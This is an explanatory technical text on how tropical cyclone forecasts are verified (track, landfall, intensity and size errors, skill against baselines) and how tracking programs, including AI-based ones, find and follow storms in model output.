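Suppose a storm in the northern hemisphere moves at 20 km/h, and the forecast centre is 90 km behind the real one and 120 km to the right of its path. The along-track error is −90 km, the cross-track error is +120 km, and the position error is $\sqrt{90^2+120^2}=150$ km. At 20 km/h, 90 km takes 4.5 hours, so the forecast is about 4.5 hours late. If the storm moved at 5 km/h instead, the position error would still be 150 km, but the forecast would be about 18 hours late.

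The calculation above divides by the real storm's speed, which gives the time since the real storm was level with the forecast centre. Dividing by the forecast storm's speed instead gives the time the forecast storm still needs to draw level with the real storm's current position, which is closer to what people on the coast would experience. The hypothetical hurricane moves at 20 km/h in reality and 18 km/h in the forecast, so the forecast storm is 72 km behind after 36 hours. Dividing by the real speed gives a delay of 3.6 hours, while dividing by the forecast speed gives 4 hours, which is how late the forecast centre reaches the town.

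Both methods assume that the storm moves steadily in a straight line. Suppose a storm moving at 20 km/h travels north, turns sharply east and is now 60 km past the turn. A forecast with the correct path runs six hours late, so its storm is still 60 km south of the turn. Measured against the real storm's new heading, the forecast centre is 60 km behind and 60 km to the right. At 20 km/h, the along-track error equals a delay of three hours, half the true one, and the cross-track error wrongly implies that the forecast storm was off course.

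Verifiers calculate a storm's heading and speed from successive positions, so when a storm hardly moves, a small wobble of its centre can change the heading completely. At 1 km/h, a position error of 90 km would convert to a timing error of 90 hours. A storm that loops passes the same place twice, so a delay relative to that place has two possible values.

A delay in arrival cannot be calculated if the forecast track never reaches the place the storm hit. In 2025 the GFS, the main US global model, repeatedly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea on a path that missed Jamaica, but Melissa struck the island. The model's average five-day error for Melissa was 500 miles (about 800 km), according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). NOAA lists weak steering currents among the reasons Melissa's track was so hard to predict.

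### Scoring landfall

On a coast that slants across the storm's path, a sideways error also changes the time of landfall. Let the coast make an angle $\alpha$ with the track, and let the forecast storm follow a parallel track at the same speed $V$, displaced sideways by $c$. Its landfall is then wrong by

$$\text{distance along the coast} = \frac{c}{\sin\alpha}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{c}{V\tan\alpha}$$

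If the storm meets the coast at a right angle, a cross-track error of 120 km moves the forecast landfall by 120 km and leaves its time unchanged. If the angle is 30°, the landfall moves by 240 km, and a storm travelling at 20 km/h is forecast to arrive 10.4 hours too early or too late, depending on which way the coast slants. The forecast that was 90 km behind could therefore bring the storm ashore almost six hours early, although its along-track error alone would make it 4.5 hours late.

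Forecasting centres therefore score the place and time of landfall directly, but they must first decide what to compare. Powell and Aberson use one forecast to illustrate four possibilities for Hurricane Erin, which came ashore near Pensacola, Florida, in August 1995. The forecast, issued 64 hours before landfall, predicted that the storm would come ashore in Louisiana.

| Comparison | Distance | Timing |
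|---|---|---|
| Forecast landfall and real landfall | 231 km | 4 hours late |
| The two centres when the real storm made landfall | 160 km | not measured |
| The real landfall point and the nearest point on the forecast track | 150 km | 3 hours early |
| The two centres when the forecast storm made landfall | 220 km | not measured |

The same forecast is late by one definition and early by another. Powell and Aberson chose the first comparison because the affected public remembers where and when a storm came ashore. They applied it to official forecasts for storms that struck the United States from 1976 to 2000. For 129 forecasts issued 19 to 30 hours before the predicted landfall, the mean error was 122 km in position and 7.8 hours in timing. On average, these forecasts predicted landfall 1.6 hours too early. Powell and Aberson attribute this to deliberate caution, because a storm that speeds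 up leaves people less time to prepare.

Position errors also varied with the angle between the track and the coast. In forecasts made within 30 hours of the predicted landfall, they were 15% to 50% larger for tracks at less than 45° to the coast than for tracks at steeper angles. In forecasts made 31 to 54 hours ahead, however, the oblique tracks had slightly smaller errors, 171 km against 188 km, so other differences between storms can outweigh the effect of the angle.

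The first comparison can't be made if the storm never comes ashore. That happened with 104 of the 799 forecasts of landfall, and for these Powell and Aberson used the fourth comparison instead. The mean error of these near misses was 227 km for forecasts made 19 to 30 hours ahead. An average over only the storms that made landfall leaves out these larger errors, which may have caused unnecessary preparations.

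The India Meteorological Department's *Landfall Forecast* also reports errors in the landfall point and the landfall time separately. *Evaluation of official tropical cyclone landfall forecast issued by India Meteorological Department* gives average point errors of 67, 95 and 124 km and average time errors of 4, 7 and 2 hours for forecasts 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead in 2009–2013. The smaller time error at 72 hours is unlikely to mean that three-day forecasts were better at timing than one-day forecasts, because a few storms can easily produce such a result.

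Some users care much more about where a storm will hit than when. *A Time Neighborhood Method for the Verification of Landfalling Typhoon Track Forecast* (2023) argues that governments prepare according to the predicted landfall position and can ignore a slight timing error, so it proposes allowing some difference in time when verifying the position. Similarly, a storm that moves very slowly along the expected path stays inside the forecast cone on public hurricane maps, as the Hurricane Watch Net explains, even though its position error may be very large.

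### Strength and size

Let $f_n$ be the forecast intensity in case $n$ and $o_n$ the observed intensity. Verifiers calculate two averages:

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n|f_n-o_n|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n(f_n-o_n)$$

If one forecast is 20 knots too strong and another 20 knots too weak, the mean absolute error is 20 knots and the bias is zero. A positive bias in wind means the forecast storms are too strong, but a positive bias in central pressure means they are too weak, because stronger storms have lower pressure.

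Intensity error is calculated without regard to the forecast storm's position, but a mistake in timing or track can still cause it. Suppose a storm strengthens steadily from 60 to 100 knots in a day, and the forecast predicts the same strengthening but starts it 12 hours late. Halfway through the day the forecast is 20 knots too weak, and it stays that far off until the real storm stops strengthening. If a forecast keeps a storm at sea when the real one crosses an island, the forecast storm will usually be too strong afterwards, even if the model handles intensity well.

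*Rapid intensification*, a rise in intensity of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, causes some of the largest errors. In the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues count 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025. The official 48-hour intensity forecasts had a mean absolute error of 13.7 knots that year, against a target of 10 knots, which they attribute mainly to the high proportion of rapid intensification. They also score rapid intensification as a yes-or-no event, using the threat score, which they call the critical success index.

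Forecasting centres predict a storm's size as *wind radii*. The National Hurricane Center forecasts how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots will extend from the storm's centre in each of four quadrants. The wind-radius error is the absolute difference between the forecast and observed distances, which verifiers average over the quadrants. A quadrant may have no winds of the chosen speed, so *After a Decade Are Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Gale Force Wind Radii Forecasts Now Skillful?* scores the probability of detection and of false detection as well as the mean absolute error and bias.

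An error in a storm's predicted size changes the predicted arrival time of the wind even when the track forecast is perfect. Powell and Aberson estimate that gale-force winds typically arrive about ten hours before the centre does. The observed wind radii are themselves uncertain. In 2012, the National Hurricane Center still considered its after-the-event estimates of these radii too unreliable for a formal verification. Its report on 2025 includes some baseline statistics, with a warning that the data are often insufficient over much of the Atlantic.

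### Allowing for easy and difficult storms

A season of storms that move steadily west will produce smaller position errors than a season of storms that stall and turn, even if the forecasting system is the same. To allow for this, verifiers compare each set of forecasts with a simple baseline. For tracks the usual one is CLIPER, short for "climatology and persistence". It predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, without any information about the present state of the atmosphere. If $e_b$ is the mean error of the baseline and $e_f$ the mean error of the forecasts being tested, then

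$$\text{skill} = 100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}$$

A skill of 75% means the forecast error is a quarter of CLIPER's. Zero means the forecast was no better than CLIPER, and a negative value means it was worse. Powell and Aberson reverse the sign, so in their graphs a skilful forecast has a negative value.

For intensity, the National Hurricane Center uses a similar baseline called Decay-SHIFOR, which also accounts for storms weakening over land. The baseline helps show whether larger errors come from worse forecasts or harder storms. In the 2025 Atlantic season, official intensity errors from 60 to 120 hours ahead were 40% to 50% above their averages for the previous five years, while Decay-SHIFOR's errors were up to 90% above their own five-year averages. The storms were unusually hard to forecast, and the skill of the official forecasts stayed close to its record high.

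CLIPER is an imperfect measure of forecast difficulty. Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished study of the years 1990–2009, in which CLIPER's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. They consider it suitable for a whole season or longer and less useful for a single storm.

### Reading a season's results

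The Met Office published these results for its global model in the South-west Indian Ocean in 2025–26. They cover tropical storms and stronger cyclones west of 90° E. Because this is the southern hemisphere, a positive cross-track error is to the left.

| Lead time | Cases | Mean along-track error | Mean cross-track error | Mean position error | Skill against CLIPER | Pressure bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
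| 24 h | 86 | −8 km | 12 km | 63 km | 69% | 3.7 hPa |
| 48 h | 71 | −20 km | 26 km | 93 km | 78% | 5.8 hPa |
| 72 h | 58 | −42 km | 35 km | 149 km | 73% | 6.6 hPa |
| 96 h | 46 | −67 km | −6 km | 224 km | not given | 8.5 hPa |
| 120 h | 35 | −94 km | −87 km | 320 km | not given | 7.4 hPa |
| 144 h | 26 | −30 km | −41 km | 409 km | not given | 8.2 hPa |
| 168 h | 18 | −152 km | 241 km | 606 km | not given | 12.9 hPa |

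At 96 hours, the average forecast centre was 67 km behind the real one and 6 km to the right, but the mean position error was 224 km. The first two figures are averages of signed errors, so a forecast 200 km ahead and another 200 km behind cancel to zero. These averages indicate whether the forecasts lean in one direction. The mean position error measures how far a typical forecast misses, because it averages distances, which are always positive and cannot cancel.

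The Met Office describes the along-track results as a small slow bias, but the evidence for one at 96 hours is weak. If the errors scatter equally in all directions, a mean position error of 224 km implies a standard deviation of roughly 170 km along the track. With 46 independent cases, the uncertainty in the average along-track error would be about 25 km, and the reported average of −67 km would be a clear sign of slowness. However, the cases came from at most 11 storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors. If each storm counts only once, the uncertainty is about 50 km, and a model with no slow bias could fairly easily produce an average of −67 km. The averages are negative at every lead time in the table, which makes a slow bias more plausible, but they come from the same few storms.

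Combining regions can hide errors as well. At 168 hours, the forecasts were on average 241 km to the left in the South-west Indian Ocean and 114 km to the right in the Australian region, but the mean cross-track error in the Met Office's table for the whole southern hemisphere is only 22 km. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* shows a consistent leftward error in the north-east Pacific, which grew from 35 km at 72 hours to 223 km at 168 hours. That consistency would give a developer more reason to look for a fault in the model there.

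In the table, the skill of 78% at 48 hours implies that CLIPER's mean error was about 420 km, against 93 km for the model. The positive pressure bias at every lead time means the forecast storms were too weak on average. The position error of 606 km at 168 hours is well above the region's average of 460 km for the previous five seasons, but it is the mean of only 18 cases, and a few very bad forecasts can raise a mean considerably. Cangialosi and colleagues found this in the National Hurricane Center's own track forecasts for 2021–25, in which the mean error was higher than the median at every lead time.

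### How fast the errors grow

Froude and colleagues used storm tracking to compare the growth of position and intensity errors in extratropical storms. They studied storms from two winters and two summers between 1990 and 2001, defining a storm as a centre of strong rotation about 1.5 km above sea level that lasted at least two days and travelled more than 1,000 km. They measured intensity by the strength of the rotation. The forecast model was much coarser than today's, with a shortest wavelength of about 250 km, so the results are not a guide to current accuracy.

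The position error grew almost linearly with lead time, slightly faster at the end. The intensity error grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Froude and colleagues concluded that the model was better at predicting where storms would go than how strong they would be. The two curves have different units, so their heights cannot be compared, but the levelling off may mean that the intensity error had come close to the most that two unrelated storms can differ in strength. The distance between two storms can keep increasing for much longer.

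A likely reason for the difference is that large wind patterns steer a storm, while its growth depends on how it tilts with height, which the model may have represented badly. Tropical cyclones grow by a different process, but their forecasts have a similar history. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the National Hurricane Center's track errors in the Atlantic at 24 to 72 hours have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, while its intensity errors have fallen only modestly.

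Froude and colleagues also found that forecast storms moved more slowly than real ones on average. The bias was small in the southern hemisphere and larger in the northern. They could not explain it, but suggested that it might come from a numerical error caused by the model's limited resolution.

To estimate how much better the forecasts could become, they adapted a method that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1982. They compared two forecasts of the same storm that started 24 hours apart. If the model behaves like the atmosphere, the two forecast storms should diverge as fast as two real storms would from similarly different starting conditions. The forecasts diverged from the real storms faster than from each other, and the gap is an estimate of the error that a better model could remove. By this estimate, a better model could forecast position as accurately as the existing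 model does 1 to 1.5 days closer to the event, and intensity as accurately as it does 2 to 3 days closer. When the two forecasts started only six hours apart, these estimates rose by about 1.5 days.

These estimates assume that the model's storms diverge at a realistic rate. They cover only the forecast storms that Froude and colleagues could match to a real one, about 42% in the northern winters, so the errors describe the better forecasts. The averages at each lead time also mix storms that existed at the start of the run with storms that formed up to three days later, whose tracks had less time to diverge.

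### Moving the grid with the storm

Position, maximum wind and a few wind radii leave out most of a storm's structure. A storm-centred comparison keeps the whole field, on a grid that moves with the storm. Fehnel applied this method to the winter of 2013–14, locating each cyclone by its strongest rotation and lowest height on the 850-hPa pressure surface. Fehnel wanted to show forecasters which errors to expect around a cyclone, and developers how the model handles one.

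To remove the position error completely, a verifier has to centre each field on its own storm. If $\mathbf{c}^f_n$ and $\mathbf{c}^o_n$ are the forecast and observed centres in case $n$, and $\mathbf{r}$ is a position relative to the centre, the mean error there is

$$\bar{e}(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\left[x_n(\mathbf{c}^f_n+\mathbf{r})-y_n(\mathbf{c}^o_n+\mathbf{r})\right]$$

If the verifier centres each field on its own storm, the difference between the fields is zero everywhere for a forecast storm that is perfect except for its position. If the verifier centres both fields on the real storm instead, the position errors remain and make the average forecast storm look too broad and weak, as averaging over a storm's possible positions would. A developer might then try to correct a weakness that none of the individual forecasts had.

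Even with separate centres, averaging can hide errors. If half the forecasts have too much wind north of the centre and half have too little, the mean error there can be zero. A grid also has many points, so some will show an apparently significant error by chance. Fehnel therefore tested whether the pattern of errors as a whole was significant, rather than testing each point separately.

Centring the fields also cannot remove the effects of a storm's surroundings. If the forecast storm is still over warm water when the real one has moved inland, their winds will differ partly because they are over different surfaces. This difference would appear on the grid as an error in structure, although a better track forecast might have prevented it.

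## How does a program find a tropical cyclone in a forecast and follow it?

A forecast run consists of maps of pressure, wind and temperature, often one set for every six hours, and a program called a tracker has to find the storms in them and work out their paths. When ECMWF described its own tracker in 2002, there was no international standard, and several forecasting centres had written their own programs. Most trackers still follow the same steps. The program looks for points that resemble the centre of a storm, discards those that are too weak or of the wrong kind, links the rest from one map to the next, and ends the path when it finds no suitable point. It then reads the storm's strength from the fields around each centre.

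### The fields that show a centre

The most obvious sign of a cyclone is a minimum in sea-level pressure. Another is rotation, which meteorologists measure as vorticity. If $u$ is the eastward wind and $v$ the northward wind, then

$$\zeta = \frac{\partial v}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial u}{\partial y}$$

Cyclones turn anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere, where their vorticity is positive, and clockwise in the southern, where it is negative. Trackers usually use the vorticity on the 850-hPa pressure surface, about 1.5 km above sea level.

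A travelling low of the middle latitudes also has low pressure and strong rotation. To exclude it, a tracker can test for a warm core. Warm air takes up more room, so the layer between two pressure surfaces is thicker where the air is warmer. For a layer of mean temperature $\bar T$ between pressures $p_1$ and $p_2$, the thickness is

$$h = \frac{R\,\bar T}{g}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $R$ is the gas constant for dry air and $g$ is gravity. Between 500 and 300 hPa, each extra degree adds about 15 metres, so a warm core appears as a bulge in the thickness.

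These signs are not always in the same place. According to ECMWF, the strongest vorticity usually lies close to the lowest pressure, but the two can be considerably apart in a very asymmetric storm. The point of lightest wind is even less reliable in a weak storm. Near the centre, the air turns roughly like a solid disc, with a wind speed of $\zeta r/2$ at distance $r$. A uniform background wind $U$ leaves the vorticity unchanged but moves the calm point by $2U/\zeta$. A background wind of 5 m/s therefore moves it 10 km in a strong storm with a vorticity of $10^{-3}$ per second, and 100 km in a weak storm with a tenth of that vorticity. Nguyen (2014) lists other definitions that researchers with better data have used, including a radar method that chooses the point around which the circling wind is strongest near the radius of maximum wind.

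The GFDL tracker, named after the US laboratory where Timothy Marchok developed it, finds a storm's centre separately in nine parameters, at heights from the surface up to the 700-hPa level, and averages the positions so that it doesn't rely on one parameter alone (Marchok, 2018, *Factors Important for Tropical Cyclone Tracking in NWP Output*). In a plain average of nine, one fix that lands on the wrong feature 270 km away shifts the result by only 30 km. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction introduced the tracker in 1998 (Marchok, *How the NCEP Tropical Cyclone Tracker Works*). The version in use around 2002 used seven parameters: sea-level pressure, and the vorticity, height and wind on the 850- and 700-hPa surfaces.

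### Deciding what counts as a storm

Every weather map has many small dips in pressure and patches of rotation, so a tracker needs thresholds to pick out cyclones. ECMWF's 2002 tracker required a vorticity of at least $7\times10^{-5}$ per second and a central pressure no higher than 1010 hPa. The vorticity test is lenient. The average vorticity inside a circle of radius $R$ is $2v/R$, where $v$ is the average wind around the edge, so a wind of 3.5 m/s circling at a radius of 100 km is enough to pass.

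The same formula shows why a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Suppose a storm has winds of 40 m/s at 40 km from its centre and 15 m/s at 200 km. Its average vorticity is $2\times10^{-3}$ per second inside the smaller circle and $1.5\times10^{-4}$ inside the larger one. A coarse model that can represent only the average over the larger circle has less than a tenth of the peak vorticity. Camargo and Zebiak (2002), in *Improving the Detection and Tracking of Tropical Cyclones in Atmospheric General Circulation Models*, used coarse models of this kind for seasonal forecasts and fitted the thresholds to each model and ocean basin.

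Froude and colleagues deliberately coarsened their fields before searching for extratropical storms. They removed features with wavelengths below about 950 km, which would have produced many spurious centres, and those of about 8,000 km or more, which belong to planet-wide waves. Their threshold for these smoothed maps was $10^{-5}$ per second, a seventh of ECMWF's. The two thresholds apply to different quantities, so the lower one does not mean the search was seven times more sensitive.

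A fixed pressure threshold has a different weakness, because normal pressure varies from place to place. A depression of 1011 hPa in surroundings of 1018 hPa fails ECMWF's test although it is 7 hPa deep, while a dip from 1004 to 1003 hPa passes. TempestExtremes, a tracking program widely used in climate research, instead measures depth relative to the surroundings. With its common settings for tropical cyclones, the pressure must rise by at least 2 hPa in every direction within 5.5° (about 610 km) of the minimum. The thickness of the layer between 500 and 300 hPa must also fall by 6 metres within 6.5° of its peak, which corresponds to a core only about 0.4 °C warmer than its surroundings.

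Choosing each of these numbers requires judgement. Enz, Engelmann and Lohmann (2023), in *Use of threshold parameter variation for tropical cyclone tracking*, call the choice generally subjective. They run many combinations of thresholds in parallel and group the resulting tracks. A storm detected by nearly every combination is more reliably identified than one detected by only a few.

### Following a storm one step at a time

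Once a tracker has a centre, it can predict roughly where the next one should be and search there. ECMWF's 2002 tracker made this first guess from the storm's last movement and the surrounding wind:

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{guess}} = \mathbf{r}(t)+w\,\big[\mathbf{r}(t)-\mathbf{r}(t-\delta t)\big]+(1-w)\,\mathbf{V}\,\delta t$$

Here $\mathbf{r}(t)$ is the current centre, $\delta t$ is the time between maps, and $\mathbf{V}$ is the steering flow, the broad current that carries the storm along. ECMWF estimated $\mathbf{V}$ by averaging the wind at 850, 700 and 500 hPa. It first smoothed the fields to remove features shorter than about 2,000 km, so that the storm's own winds would not distort the estimate. The weight $w$ was a half for the main forecast, which had maps every six hours, and a third for the ensemble, which had them every twelve, because past motion predicts future motion less well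 over a longer interval.

If a storm has moved 150 km west in the past six hours and the steering flow would carry it 108 km west in the next six, the first guess is 129 km to the west. The program then follows three steps:

1. It finds the strongest vorticity in a box 7° by 7° centred on the first guess.
2. It places a similar box around that point and finds the lowest pressure.
3. It estimates where the minimum lies between grid points, and this becomes the new centre.

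A simple way to do the last step is to fit a parabola through neighbouring values. If three points 0.5° apart have pressures of 990, 986 and 988 hPa, the parabola's minimum lies about 0.08°, or 9 km, from the middle point towards the 988 hPa point.

The track ended if the centre moved more than 45° from the equator, or if its vorticity or pressure failed to meet the threshold. The program recorded the reason for any early end, so a verifier can tell whether a gap means that the storm dissipated in the forecast or that it crossed the latitude limit.

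The tracker that came with Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather is simpler. It starts from the storm's known position and at each step looks for a local pressure minimum within 445 km of the previous centre, without first estimating the new position from the storm's motion or the steering winds. Vorticity at 850 hPa must reach $5\times10^{-5}$ per second within 278 km of the minimum, and there are further tests for storms that are over land or have become extratropical. With six-hour steps, a 445 km radius allows a storm to move at up to 74 km/h. Most tropical cyclones move far more slowly, so the search circle is much larger than necessary and may contain other lows.

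### Linking centres across a whole run

TempestExtremes first detects every acceptable centre at every time in the run, then links those that lie close enough together at successive times. Its common settings allow up to 8° (about 890 km) between linked centres and gaps of up to 24 hours in a track. The finished track must last at least 54 hours and have winds of at least 10 m/s at ten or more points.

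A program that links each centre to the nearest one on the next map can confuse two storms. Suppose two lows 400 km apart travel east at 25 km/h, one behind the other, and the maps are twelve hours apart. Each low moves 300 km between maps, so the rear low ends up 100 km from where the front one was. The program would then continue the front low's track with the rear low. With maps every six hours, each low would move only 150 km, and the program would link both correctly.

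The method of Kevin Hodges, a meteorologist at the University of Reading, prevents such mistakes by judging whole paths. Froude and colleagues used it for their storms. It assigns a cost to every change in direction or speed, and chooses the set of tracks with the lowest total. For three successive centres, let $\mathbf{a}$ be the movement from the first to the second and $\mathbf{b}$ the movement from the second to the third. On a flat map, the cost is

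$$\psi = w_1\left(1-\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}||\mathbf{b}|}\right)+w_2\left(1-\frac{2\sqrt{|\mathbf{a}||\mathbf{b}|}}{|\mathbf{a}|+|\mathbf{b}|}\right)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the importance of direction and speed. The first bracket is 0 for straight motion, 1 for a right-angled turn and 2 for a reversal. The second is 0 for steady speed and 0.2 if the storm covers 100 km in one step and 400 km in the next. The program exchanges centres between tracks for as long as this reduces the total. In the example of the two lows, the correct links cost nothing. The wrong link sends the front low 100 km backwards after it has been moving forwards, which gives the direction term its highest value.

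The method needs the complete run because it uses later positions to decide earlier links. A step-by-step tracker can work while the forecast is still being computed, but it cannot undo a wrong link. The smoothness requirement also penalizes some real movements, since tropical cyclones sometimes stall, loop or turn sharply.

| Tracker | Sign of a centre | Where the next centre may lie | Main conditions |
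|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, 2002 | strongest vorticity, then lowest pressure | 7° box around a first guess, then a similar box around the vorticity centre | vorticity at least 7 × 10⁻⁵ per second; pressure at most 1010 hPa; within 45° of the equator |
| Pangu-Weather | pressure minimum | within 445 km of the last centre | vorticity at least 5 × 10⁻⁵ per second within 278 km |
| TempestExtremes, common settings | pressure minimum | within 8° (890 km) of the last centre | low at least 2 hPa deep; warm core; at least 54 hours |
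| Hodges's method, as Froude and colleagues used it | vorticity peak on smoothed maps | wherever the tracks are smoothest overall | vorticity at least 10⁻⁵ per second; at least 2 days and 1,000 km |

### Starting from a known storm, or searching without one

A *seeded* tracker starts from the reported position of a real storm. ECMWF's 2002 tracker followed a storm only if a warning centre had reported it within a six-hour window around the start of the run. Those reports, usually issued every six hours, give the storm's position, direction of movement, maximum wind and central pressure. A *free* tracker searches every map for storms without these reports.

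Seeding establishes from the start which real storm a track belongs to. It also allows lenient thresholds, because the storm is already known to exist. But the reported position may differ from the storm's position in the model. In a sample from September 2001, the centres in ECMWF's analyses were on average about 60 nautical miles (111 km) from the observed ones, so the program has to search some distance around the reported position even at the first step.

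A seeded tracker ignores any storm that forms during the forecast. In an example from Froude and colleagues, a forecast started at 12 UTC on 5 January 1991 produced an Atlantic storm 30 hours later, six hours after the real one appeared in the analyses. A tracker seeded at the start of that run would have had nothing to follow, although the forecast was a success. Studying genesis therefore requires free tracking. Counting storms in climate simulations does too, because the simulated storms don't correspond to real ones. Climate researchers also run free trackers over past analyses. Bourdin, Fromang and colleagues (2022), in *Intercomparison of four algorithms for detecting tropical cyclones using ERA5*, compared four of them on ERA5, a long, consistent series of ECMWF analyses.

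A program that is free to find new storms also finds more doubtful ones, and requiring a minimum lifetime is one way to remove them. But the rule removes real candidates too, if they form late in the forecast. If a track must last 54 hours, a storm that forms after day 7.75 of a ten-day run cannot qualify, however strong it becomes. After tracking, the verifier must also decide which free track, if any, corresponds to each real storm.

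Some detectors do not use hand-written tests. TCDetect, for example, is a neural network trained to recognise whether weather fields contain a tropical cyclone. Galea and Hodges, in *Investigating differences between Tropical cyclone detection systems*, compare it with TRACK, the program that carries out Hodges's method. Earlier work had shown that TCDetect found most storms, particularly those of hurricane strength. After a storm is recognised, its positions must still be linked into a path.

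### Reading off the intensity

After locating the centre, the tracker records the storm's minimum pressure and searches the surrounding area for the strongest wind ten metres above the surface. According to the Developmental Testbed Center, which formerly supported users of the GFDL tracker, that tracker also reports the wind radii and the radius of the outermost closed isobar, the last line of equal pressure that encircles the storm. For its charts of storm wind, ECMWF used a 7° box around the centre, which is large enough to include strong winds unrelated to the storm.

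A more serious problem is that a global model's grid is too coarse to represent the narrow ring of violent wind around the eye. In ECMWF's 2001 sample, central pressures were about 18 hPa too high in the analysis and about 25 hPa too high three days into the forecast. ECMWF explained that global models were not designed to resolve such steep pressure gradients. AI models trained on coarse analyses have the same weakness, and a tracker that takes the highest wind on the grid as the storm's intensity will report too low a value.

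One remedy is to estimate the wind from the pressure, which a coarse grid represents somewhat better. The Atkinson–Holliday relation, originally fitted to typhoons in the western North Pacific, gives the maximum wind in knots as

$$V_{\max} = 6.7\,(1010-p_c)^{0.644}$$

where $p_c$ is the central pressure in hPa. A forecast storm of 950 hPa gets 94 knots, even if no grid point has a wind above 60. Alet and colleagues added this relation to TempestExtremes, with refitted constants, to give the older AI model GenCast a fairer intensity forecast. ECMWF has tried a learned version of the same idea. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, use a second AI system to correct a storm's intensity from the AIFS fields around it. In both cases the intensity is no longer a value that the weather model itself produced, so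 a verifier is scoring the model and the correction together.

### A model that draws its own storm map

WeatherNext Cyclones moves much of the tracker's work into the forecast model. Google DeepMind announced the model's open release in August 2026 (*WeatherNext*, 2026). For each ensemble member, the network forecasts the weather in six-hour steps on a 0.25° grid, and at each step it also produces maps that describe tropical cyclones. The developer kashif's public copy of the model, *WeatherNext Cyclones*, lists 16 of these maps: one for whether a cyclone exists, one each for its maximum wind, central pressure and radius of maximum wind, and twelve for its wind radii.

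The training data come from best tracks, which list each storm as rows of numbers. Alet and colleagues turned each row into maps. The existence map has a bell-shaped bump that peaks at 1 at the storm's centre and fades to zero away from it. The other maps contain the storm's recorded properties near the centre and are blank elsewhere, so the network is not penalised for its predictions there. It therefore learns to predict how strong a cyclone would be if its centre were at a given point.

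A distance of 120 km sets the size of these patches. At this size, each patch covers several grid cells, which helps the network learn, and the patches of different storms stay separate, because the closest pair of simultaneous cyclones in the record was more than 240 km apart. Alet and colleagues did not test other distances, since each would have required retraining the network, which takes a lot of computation.

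A separate program extracts the tracks from the maps. It starts from known storms, which it takes from a worldwide collection of best tracks for past seasons and from real-time reports for live forecasts. At each step it looks for each storm's bump near the storm's last position. It rejects a candidate if its existence value is below 0.3 or if too little of the bump lies within a fixed distance of the proposed centre. It then interpolates the storm's properties at that centre from the surrounding grid points. A genesis step starts new tracks for storms that form during the forecast, so the program combines seeded and free tracking.

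The first public version, released in June 2025, read each property by averaging its map over the area of the bump, giving more weight to points where a cyclone was more likely to exist. This blurred the wind radii in particular, because each of the network's values applies to one centre and the average mixed values for many possible centres. The version introduced on 25 September 2025 uses the same network but reads only the value at the centre. It also removes implausible candidates as it advances, because the earlier tracker sometimes jumped.

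Only the weather maps, not the storm maps, feed into the next forecast step, so nothing in the network directly ties a storm's strength at one step to its strength at the step before. A referee for the paper questioned whether tracks and intensities would stay continuous. Alet and colleagues replied that the underlying weather evolves smoothly, that sudden false jumps in wind would have produced many false forecasts of rapid intensification, and that forecasters had not reported any discontinuities. They could not rule out minor ones. This evidence is indirect, but the rapid-intensification check is fairly demanding, because a false rise of 30 knots in a day would count as an error.

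A conventional tracker applies a programmer's definition of a tropical cyclone, whereas this network imitates the decisions in the historical record, so nobody has to choose thresholds for vorticity or warmth. Alet and colleagues did still set the 0.3 limit by hand, as a rule of thumb. The network also learns the record's inconsistencies. Alet and colleagues describe the exact time and place of genesis as especially noisy, and mention that forecasters at the National Hurricane Center asked that future versions not rely on the Center's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists.

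### Why tracks break

Weak and newly formed storms are hard to track because they may have several small centres of rotation and hardly any pressure minimum. In a tracker such as ECMWF's, a single failed test ends the track. A storm whose vorticity dips to $6.9\times10^{-5}$ per second on one map is lost for the rest of the run, even if it becomes a hurricane two days later. TempestExtremes allows a 24-hour gap, so a track can continue after a brief dip, but this can also join two unrelated lows. Froude and colleagues also forecast the January 1991 storm using only satellite data and surface pressure. In that forecast, the storm did not begin to deepen until day 2, and its track stopped at day 3.25. They do not say why it stopped, but a storm that stays weak is closer to the threshold.

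A track can break when a storm has two centres, even if the storm is strong. In the forecast from 5 January 1991, the storm developed a double centre. Hodges's method followed one of the two until they merged at day 4.25. The position then changed too abruptly for the method to continue the track, which ended at 18 UTC on 9 January, twelve hours after the real storm had peaked over the United Kingdom. The real storm continued across Scandinavia into Russia for about another day and a half. Until the break, the forecast storm had followed almost exactly the same path as the real one, slightly too slowly, so the track ended early because of the tracking method rather than a poor forecast. A step-by-step tracker with a wide search area might have picked up the merged centre.

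A wider search area, however, increases the risk that the program will jump to another low, as ECMWF warned. Its tracker used two boxes in succession, so if both were 7° wide, the final pressure minimum could lie up to 7° of latitude, or nearly 780 km, from the first guess. If a tropical cyclone decays near a deepening mid-latitude low, the program may follow the low and wrongly report that the storm has suddenly accelerated and strengthened. The program may also jump between two tropical cyclones that circle each other (the Fujiwhara effect). Narrowing the search reduces these risks but loses fast storms, so a good first guess is valuable because it allows a smaller search area.

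Over mountains, sea-level pressure is unreliable because it is calculated for air that does not exist, using an assumed temperature. At a height of 2,000 metres, changing that temperature by 5 °C changes the result by about 4 hPa, twice the depth that TempestExtremes requires of a storm. The 850-hPa surface, which most trackers use to detect rotation, also lies below ground there. When a typhoon crosses Taiwan, whose mountains rise to nearly 4,000 metres, a second low can develop on the far side while the original centre fades, and a tracker may stop or jump across the island. TempestExtremes' common settings require at least ten points of a track to lie over surfaces below 150 metres. This removes false storms over high ground without ending tracks at the coast, but it can also remove a short-lived storm that soon moves inland.

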